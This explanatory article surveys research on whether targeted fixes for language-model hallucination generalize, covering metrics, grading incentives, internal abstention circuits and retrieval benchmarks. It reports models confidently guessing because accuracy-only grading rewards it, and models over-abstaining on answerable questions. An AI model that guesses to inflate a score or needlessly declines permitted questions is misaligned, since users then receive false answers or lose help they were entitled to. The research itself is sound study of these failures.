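# Do targeted hallucination fixes generalize, or do they move errors elsewhere?

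## Hallucinations, fixes and how to measure both

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, summarize documents and write code, but also lets it produce statements that are false, or that nothing in its training or sources supports, in the same assured tone as its correct ones. Such statements are usually called hallucinations, though "fabrication" and "confabulation" mean the same thing. Developers try to prevent hallucinations with narrow fixes. It is fairly easy to show that a fix lowers the error count on a test its developers chose, but much harder to show that the model now hallucinates less in general, because the errors may only have changed form and common measures of hallucination can hide the change.

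Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model delivers without appropriate qualification. They treat a wrong answer with an honest hedge as a hypothesis that the user can check. Most tests are cruder. They sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, and count every wrong answer the model commits to.

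### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

A model's statement can be false about the world, or it can be unfaithful to a document the model was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the Olympics to show that either failure can occur without the other. If a document places the 2024 Summer Games on Mars and a model is asked where the document puts them, the answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful. If a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Games, the answer "Tokyo" is false but consistent with everything the model learned. A model may also invent details, such as a unique collection of novels when asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

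Researchers label these cases inconsistently. Most call a statement that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine and a summary claiming that they rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the supplied text can neither support nor refute, but researchers disagree about what to check it against. Bang and colleagues check it against the training data, so by their definition "Tokyo" is not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also allow a check against external reality. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, instead uses the terms factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the input). The broad definition, a confident statement that is false or unsupported, covers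 every case above, including "Tokyo".

A fix for one failure may do nothing for the other. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can stop the Storyhouse answer, but it adds no knowledge. Giving the model a current encyclopedia page can correct "Tokyo", but the model may misread the page.

### Four fixes

In retrieval augmentation, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question.

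Abstention training changes the model itself, so that it declines questions it would probably get wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its two versions. In training by examples, developers find questions beyond the model's knowledge, write "I don't know" as the target answer, and train the model further on these examples. In training by reward, the model answers freely and receives a score for each attempt. TruthRL, one such method, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

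Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that could cause harm, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon, even when the model could answer correctly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts this as a form of abstention. Here it is more useful to separate refusing a harmful request from abstaining for lack of knowledge, since one of the open questions is whether training one changes the other.

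Activation steering pushes a model toward or away from a behavior without changing its weights. As the model writes, an operator adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. Researchers usually derive the vector from pairs of contrasting prompts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that needed only 20 pairs.

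### What can happen to a question

Some responses do not fit neatly into the categories correct, wrong and abstained. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on features of the video game *Minecraft* that the game's wiki documented only after the models' training data ended. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, which no model could have known. Gemma 4 31B properly abstained, answering that its documents listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, answered eight. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and provided zero points, then gave the figure for golden armor instead.

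That third reply is a premise denial. It makes a claim about the world that the model had no grounds for, even if the claim happens to be true, so Thakur and colleagues don't count it as an abstention, although it sounds cautious. When they rescored their data under a lenient rule that did count it, their findings about retrieval held, but those about step-by-step "thinking" and newer models changed.

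Researchers face similar choices in classifying other borderline replies. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has a separate class for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, where a model declines to answer and then guesses anyway. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) counts any answer that the model marks "unsure" as an abstention, even though the model has given an answer.

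### The measures

Write *C* for the number of correct answers, *W* for wrong ones (premise denials included), *A* for abstentions and *N* for all questions. Leaving partly correct answers aside:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{N}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{C+W}{N}$$

$$\text{accuracy on attempted questions}=\frac{C}{C+W}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

This hallucination rate is the one Jackson and colleagues use, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses the same denominator. Many other papers also report a "hallucination rate" but use a different denominator. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, *W*/*N*, and Bang and colleagues divide them by attempted questions, *W*/(*C*+*W*).

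Over-abstention needs a further piece of information, namely which questions the model could have answered. An and Xu get it by running the original model first and labeling every question it answers correctly as known. If there are *K* known questions and the repaired model abstains on *K*ₐ of them, then

$$\text{over-abstention rate}=\frac{K_A}{K}$$

Wen and colleagues and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* both use a looser version, the share of all answerable questions on which the model abstains. That version also penalizes a model for declining questions it would have got wrong, which is what abstention training is meant to teach. The stricter version is also flawed, because it counts a lucky guess before the fix as knowledge.

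### Two fixes, one misleading number

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 answerable questions, then tries two different fixes.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50% | 95% | 53% | 90% |
| Fix A | 400 | 200 | 400 | 40% | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| Fix B | 490 | 200 | 310 | 49% | 69% | 71% | 39% |

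Fix B is better. Both fixes leave 200 wrong answers, but B keeps 90 more right ones. A still has the lower hallucination rate because its 90 extra abstentions enlarge the rate's denominator. If every lost correct answer became an abstention, A over-abstains on 20% of the known questions and B on 2%.

The choice of denominator also affects which fix looks better. The rate is 20% for both fixes when the denominator is all questions, but 29% for B and 33% for A when it is only attempted questions. Three papers could therefore each accurately report a "hallucination rate" from these data and reach different conclusions: that A is better, that the two are tied, or that B is better.

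Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate, without improving any of the model's decisions. Discarding a random 60% of the original model's answers leaves 200 correct, 180 wrong and 620 abstentions. The hallucination rate is then 22.5%, lower than with either fix, but accuracy on attempted questions stays at 53%, which shows that the remaining answers are no more reliable.

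Combining everything into one score does not avoid this problem, because the score must assign a value to abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while *W*/*N* counts it as a correct answer. Jackson and colleagues chose the midpoint for their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. B does beat A on that index, 29 to 20. But a model that abstained from every question would score zero, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

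A and B are easy to compare because B has higher coverage and is more accurate on the questions it attempts. Most real comparisons are harder. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They propose comparing error rates at the same coverage. Yona and colleagues complain that, without this step, claimed reductions in hallucination often come only from raising the answering threshold, the level of confidence above which the model answers.

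Two models sometimes happen to have the same share of correct answers, which allows a fair comparison of their hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated at a rate of 30% and Gemma at 58.7%. Llama abstained more often without giving fewer correct descriptions than Gemma on this test.

### Where the errors can go

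When a fix lowers the number of hallucinations counted, it may have replaced them with over-abstention, lost accuracy or skill, another kind of falsehood, or failures in a domain nobody tested. Each of these can be tested for, and a single bad outcome can belong to more than one category.

Answerable control questions reveal over-abstention. On HalluLens's short questions, which come from Wikipedia pages that the models had presumably read, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate per attempt of 13 models from 2024 and earlier, at 27%, but it abstained on 57% of the questions. GPT-4o got 45% of its attempts wrong but abstained on only 4% of the questions and gave the most correct answers. A test made only of unanswerable questions would have missed Llama's over-abstention. DeclineCraft pairs its 300 unanswerable questions with 700 answerable ones for this reason. When Thakur and colleagues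 used a prompt from another benchmark that tells models to answer only from the supplied text, the models declined many of the answerable questions. These controls are imperfect because DeclineCraft's search step found the needed passage for only 91% of the answerable questions, so some abstentions on the rest were reasonable.

Checking whether a fix has damaged other skills requires testing the model on unrelated tasks. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive about common knowledge, or less helpful with reasoning and code. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) measured side effects in models that handle images as well as text. It applied methods that reduce hallucination by changing how a model picks its words, then tested general visual ability. Of 18 settings that required fine-grained perception, two improved by more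 than 1%, and the large majority got worse. Most changes across the whole test were modest.

Scoring each type of error separately shows whether a fix has replaced one error with another. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for wrong stored facts, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and broken instructions. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on worked mathematics problems, its error rate fell from 95% to 89% on mathematics, but rose from 43% to 67% on questions about wrong stored facts and from 35% to 62% on following instructions. One small model and one training set are thin evidence about reasoning training in general, but the mathematics result alone would have looked like an improvement. Premise denial needs a separate score for the same reason. Thakur and colleagues could switch "thinking" on and off in 13 models. In eight of them, switching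 it on without retrieval significantly reduced honest abstentions, most often replacing them with premise denials.

Errors can also move to a domain nobody tested, and the only way to detect this is to test on subjects and question types that the fix never touched. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on a set of fill-in-the-blank facts using R-Tuning, an established method that teaches models to abstain through examples. On new questions from the same set, accuracy fell from 49% to 41%, a tolerable loss given that the model now abstained well. On general trivia it fell from 68% to 26%, and on school science from 65% to 15%. An and Xu were comparing R-Tuning with a reward-based method of their own, which they were promoting. Their method also reduced science accuracy, from 65% to 52%, but kept trivia accuracy at 62%, so losses as large as R-Tuning's are avoidable.

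Models that learn to abstain can extend this more easily to new subjects than to new reasons for abstaining. A question may be unanswerable because its wording is ambiguous, the supplied context is insufficient, or no human could know the answer. A model that has learned to abstain for one of these reasons may still make up an answer when another applies. Wen and colleagues found that researchers openly disagree about whether abstention generalizes across these reasons.

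## How a model decides to answer or abstain

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict text, then train it further to be an assistant that should abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining produces errors on rare facts, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. The paper, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, refines a theory the same team published in 2025.

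### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

False statements in the training text explain some hallucinations, but a pretrained model would make errors even if every training statement were true. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a task that sounds easier: judging whether a finished statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. An examiner counts a statement as judged "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

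$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, err_test is the share of the test the model gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration: the gap between the probability the model puts on statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because any gap means that rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

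The proof considers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model puts a falsehood above the cutoff, it generates that falsehood with a probability at least twice the item's weight in the test. If it puts true statements below the cutoff, calibration means that it still gives everything below the cutoff about the right total probability. But it spreads that probability thinly, and since true statements are few, most of it goes to false ones.

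Birthdays fit these conditions well. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is close to zero. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays, so it can't tell the right date from the wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new to the sample. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, so the theorem predicts nothing about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

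Other errors have different causes. In the earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly. But step-by-step reasoning can't recover a birthday the model never saw in training, so a fix that works on letter counting won't necessarily work on rare facts. Models have also often invented references to books and articles. These errors are harder to explain, because real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

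Even so, a finished product doesn't have to hallucinate. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would predict ordinary text very badly. Later training has to teach the model to abstain, but the tests used to evaluate models discourage abstaining.

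### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score (0.01) than "I don't know" (zero). The same is true for a model with a search engine whenever the search fails. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. Developers use such scores to choose training data and algorithms, and to decide which model to release.

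Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the wrong one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini because it got 20.6% right, compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest.

Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose 6 points to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose 56 points to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. GPT-5-mini had therefore been abstaining on questions it was more likely to get wrong, which an accuracy score does not reward.

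The incentive argument is plausible, but this comparison doesn't prove that grading causes hallucination. Proving it would require training similar models under different grading schemes and comparing the results.

### When answering pays

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

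$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold *t* and abstain otherwise. A penalty of 0 gives a threshold of 0, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. TruthRL's training rewards follow the same rule with *t* = 0.5.

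Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing errors to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on systems that may reject an input. They propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it. In tests, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

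### Moving the threshold or moving the frontier

A hypothetical model with perfectly calibrated confidence receives 1,000 questions. It is 90% confident on 400 of them, 60% on 300 and 20% on the other 300.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 540 | 160 | 300 | 77% | 35% |
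| Threshold 0.75 | 360 | 40 | 600 | 90% | 6% |
| Threshold 0.75, middle 300 sorted | 540 | 40 | 420 | 93% | 9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the model abstain on the middle 300 questions, which removes 120 wrong answers but also 180 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The model's total score falls from 380 to 320 if the penalty is 1, but rises from 60 to 240 if it is 3.

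If the model could separate the right answers from the wrong ones in the middle 300, it would give the 180 right answers and abstain on the other 120 questions. This would remove the same 120 errors without losing any right answers, and the model would beat both of the others under either penalty, with scores of 500 and 420. As with fixes A and B earlier, the worse model would still have the lower hallucination rate, at 6% compared with 9%.

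A model's trade-off frontier is the set of combinations of right and wrong answers it can reach by changing only its threshold. Raising the threshold moves the model along this frontier. Sorting the middle questions moves the frontier itself because it improves the model's discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. New knowledge can also move the frontier by turning wrong answers into right ones.

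The model in the example was calibrated from the start, since it got exactly 60% of the middle group right, but it couldn't tell which of those questions it would answer correctly. Correcting a model's stated confidence can help a developer choose a threshold, but it doesn't move the frontier if the model still ranks the questions in the same order.

A fix that only raises the threshold may not generalize, because it reduces errors but causes over-abstention, and the amount of over-abstention varies by subject. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would seem almost harmless on a test with few questions in the middle group, but it would remove most of the model's right answers in a subject where most questions fall in that group.

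It can be hard to tell whether a fix has made a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones or has made it abstain more readily. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, and withheld the answer if the same model judged its two responses inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most of the withheld answers were therefore wrong, which suggests that the check separated right from wrong answers well. The check also raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and the model could already choose to abstain. But these models answer too readily even when told the penalty, so part of that gain could come from a stricter threshold for answering.

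### Recognizing a name

Comparing repeated answers takes a lot of compute. A fix would need less if it could use information that the model already has before it writes anything. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such information in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest.

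Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a few active components from a large dictionary. Each component corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. Some components were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one "known" component was active on Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an "unknown" one was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". To find general components, they ranked each one by its worst result across the four types of entity and chose those that ranked highest. The strongest were in the model's middle layers. A similar search in Llama 3.1 8B also found general components.

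These components help control abstention. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" one, Gemma 2 2B abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, but it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" one, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama. The "unknown" component also reduced attention to the entity's name in later parts of the model, which disrupted the recall of facts about the entity.

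Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot, but the same components changed the chatbot's behavior. This suggests that abstention training reuses an existing recognition mechanism. If so, the training could generalize to entities that are not in its examples.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit, a group of internal parts that work together, which Anthropic found in its own model Claude. The circuit distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar entities. Claude declines to answer by default, and signs of a known entity override that default. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* gives the example of Michael Batkin, an invented person. Claude declined to answer a question about him, but began to hallucinate when researchers injected signals of familiarity.

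The same override can cause errors without any interference, because a model may recognize a name but lack the fact a user wants. Questions about invented people are a fairly easy test of abstention because the name itself is unfamiliar, so a model can pass and still make up the birthday of someone mentioned in its training data.

A signal tied to the answer would be more useful than one tied to the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one by comparing questions that Gemma 2B answered correctly with questions it answered wrongly, leaving out those on which it abstained. The best component separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning it would rank a random question from one group above a random question from the other 73% of the time (chance is 50%). That is well above chance but far from reliable, and the model still answered all of these questions.

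### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model answers a question even when it contains signs that it shouldn't. The study tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ, such as those about future events, have no known answer. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing one of the documents needed to work it out.

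Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score, or logit. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

$$\Delta=\max_{\text{answering words}}(\text{logit})-\max_{\text{abstaining words}}(\text{logit})$$

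A positive margin means the model prefers to answer. The margin correctly predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64, for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0, to 0.91, for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue, with a mean of 0.81. The models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Much of that difference comes from Qwen's higher threshold for answering, since it also declined 45% of the answerable questions, compared with 25% for Gemma.

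To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached adjustable gates to selected components of each model. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of all components in a model.

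Within the circuit, components that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. The first 70% of the layers contained, on average across models, 2.5 answering components for every abstaining one, although the ratio was only 1.2 in Gemma 3 4B. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favor of answering grew until about 80% of the way through the layers, then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered anyway, the shift toward abstaining came too late or was too weak.

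Making the correction stronger does not solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstaining components up to threefold, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but declined more answerable ones (42%, up from 32%). Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. Both changes appear to trade one type of error for the other.

Another experiment complicates the simple account in which some components promote answering and later ones suppress it. Removing the answering components made the models answer *more* often and cut the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. Nguyen and colleagues had classified components by whether they contributed more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, so an "answering" component may also help to distinguish the two. The order of events in the circuit offers a clue to why a model hallucinates,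 but not a full explanation.

### Using the unused signal

The margin sums the contributions of many components, which loses some of the information in them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, separate from the language model, to decide whether to answer based on the individual contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components. On held-out questions, it made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own margin. It reduced abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 12.7%. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the network improved discrimination rather than only shifting the threshold.

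Most of that gain came from recovering answers that the models had needlessly withheld. Half of the questions were answerable, so the published figures imply that the system still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from about 30%. The 12.2-point gain is therefore not a 12-point drop in hallucination, though a developer could choose a stricter threshold that prevents more hallucinations and recovers fewer withheld answers.

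The useful information was in the circuit. A similar network that read randomly chosen components from elsewhere in the model did no better than the margin, while simple logistic regression on the circuit's components gained 10.6 points. HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full internal states, came close to the new network and beat it in some cases. The model thus often contains a signal that a question is unanswerable but does not use it. A fix could in principle work across many subjects by using this signal, without learning each subject separately.

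Nguyen and colleagues tested this by applying their networks to two new question sets without further training. They also added two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which they located the circuit and trained a network on the original three sets. Accuracy improved in all 24 combinations of model and question set, by 6.9 points on average. It rose from 67% to 76% on SelfAware, which contains questions with no definite answer, and from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA, where irrelevant passages replace the ones needed.

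These tests are better evidence of transfer to new questions than to new reasons for abstaining. SelfAware closely resembles KUQ, and HotpotQA resembles MuSiQue, so the networks had trained on similar problems. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for a real person. Those are the errors in the middle group of the worked example. The evidence of a usable signal for them is weaker and comes mainly from the AUROC of 0.73 that Ferrando and colleagues found in a model with 2 billion parameters.

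## Retrieval augmentation

Retrieval augmentation can give a model a fact it lacks, such as a person's birthday, while better decisions about when to abstain can only stop it from inventing one. Legal research tools and news chatbots both rely on retrieval. The retrieved passages could reduce hallucination by supplying the missing fact, or by covering the subject without mentioning it, which makes the gap easier to notice. Experiments confirm both effects, but they also show that retrieval introduces its own errors and that more elaborate retrieval can undo part of the benefit.

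### From question to answer

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, describe the process with three functions. A query generator *f* turns the user's question *q* into a search query *x*. A retriever *R* returns a set of passages *C*. The language model *G* then writes the answer *y* from its instructions τ, the question and the passages:

$$x=f(q)\qquad C=R(x)\qquad y=G(\tau,q,C)$$

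Before retrieval, the developer cuts the documents into short passages, which alone can cause errors. When Itai and colleagues split long tables into pieces and shuffled them, as a search might, nearly all the models they tested failed to extract the data. The models often abstained even though they had the whole table and each piece repeated the table's headers.

Irrelevant details in a question can mislead the search. In DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* test by Thakur and colleagues, every question opens with a short scenario. The question about copper horse armor, for example, starts with a player jumping over a fence gate on horseback. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that had inspired the scenario but had nothing to do with the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the correct abstention rate (the share of unanswerable questions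 to which a model responds that it lacks the answer) rose from 51% to 57% across ten models.

The search itself usually works in one of two ways. Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. Embedding search turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's, so it can match a paraphrase but may blur exact names. Thakur and colleagues combined the two by giving each passage the score

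$$\text{score}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{60+r_l}$$

where *r*ₗ is the passage's rank in list *l*. A passage that ranks tenth in both lists (0.029) therefore beats one that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other (0.016). The five best passages went to the model. Some systems also use a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage alongside the query and reorders them. If the needed passage ends up sixth, the model never sees it, just as if the search had missed it.

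Finally, the model can misread good passages. One of Itai and colleagues' questions required meeting-room prices from three companies' rate tables. Only one table had extra notes about pricing, and the model ignored them and gave the basic fee. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes work at the company Vectara, which has tracked such failures since 2023. The paper reports that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements when the passages are relevant.

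### When the passages fall short

A wrong answer can come from a failed search or from a failure to read what the search found. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) separates the two by checking whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a deployed system could use it too.

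People labeled 115 difficult cases by whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, reproduced 93% of their labels. Joren and colleagues then used it to label questions from three established datasets. It labeled the passages sufficient for 77% of FreshQA questions, whose answers change over time, but for only about 45% of Musique and HotpotQA questions, many of which require combining several facts.

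The hand-labeled cases show how often five models from 2024 answered wrongly when they could have abstained:

| | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
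| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 18% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Even a perfect search would therefore leave errors. When the search failed, these models abstained at least half the time, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% to 52% of questions, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. A fall in abstention is harmful only if wrong answers replace the abstentions. Gemini abstained on every FreshQA question when it had no documents, which was reasonable for questions about changing facts, and the documents then supplied most of the answers.

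Results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, show that the effect of retrieval can be hard to judge from one number. On Musique, retrieval raised correct answers from 7% to 29% of questions. Abstentions (*A*) fell from 30% to 12%, and wrong answers (*W*) fell only slightly, from 64% to 59%. The model improved, but its hallucination rate, *W*/(*W* + *A*), rose from 68% to 83% because retrieval removed far more abstentions than wrong answers. On HotpotQA, abstentions barely changed and wrong answers fell from 60% to 44%.

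### Facts newer than the documents

DeclineCraft can test whether retrieval helps a model recognize a question it has no means of answering, which FreshQA, Musique and HotpotQA cannot do because their questions all have answers. Thakur and colleagues gave models one collection to search, the 2,642 pages of the *Minecraft* wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. Another 170 pages, all created after that date, supplied facts that neither the collection nor the models should contain.

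To create each question, a language model composed a scenario from old passages, picked a fact from a related passage, and wrote a question with that fact as its answer. The fact came from an old page for the 700 answerable questions and from a new one for the 300 unanswerable questions. A second model then checked that the old pages contained the answers to the answerable questions but not to the unanswerable ones, which the researchers also reviewed by hand. To detect leaks, they tested every model on the unanswerable questions without documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 20%. Its training data ended before any of the new pages existed, so it presumably guessed from the game's general rules.

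The study covers 27 models. Thirteen of them can run with or without "thinking", which gives 40 configurations in all. Each configuration answered all 1,000 questions under three conditions: without retrieval, with a single search that returned five passages, and with iterative retrieval. In the iterative condition, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds of searching. The prompts let models use their own knowledge and told them how to word an abstention. The averages were:

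| | No retrieval | Single search | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. With thinking turned off, Gemma 4 31B rose from 6% to 83%. Llama 3.3 70B answered from memory that copper horse armor provides eight armor points, but abstained after retrieving passages. But the benefit varied widely, and Qwen3-Next rose only from 9% to 13%. Larger open models answered more accurately than smaller ones but were not significantly better at abstaining.

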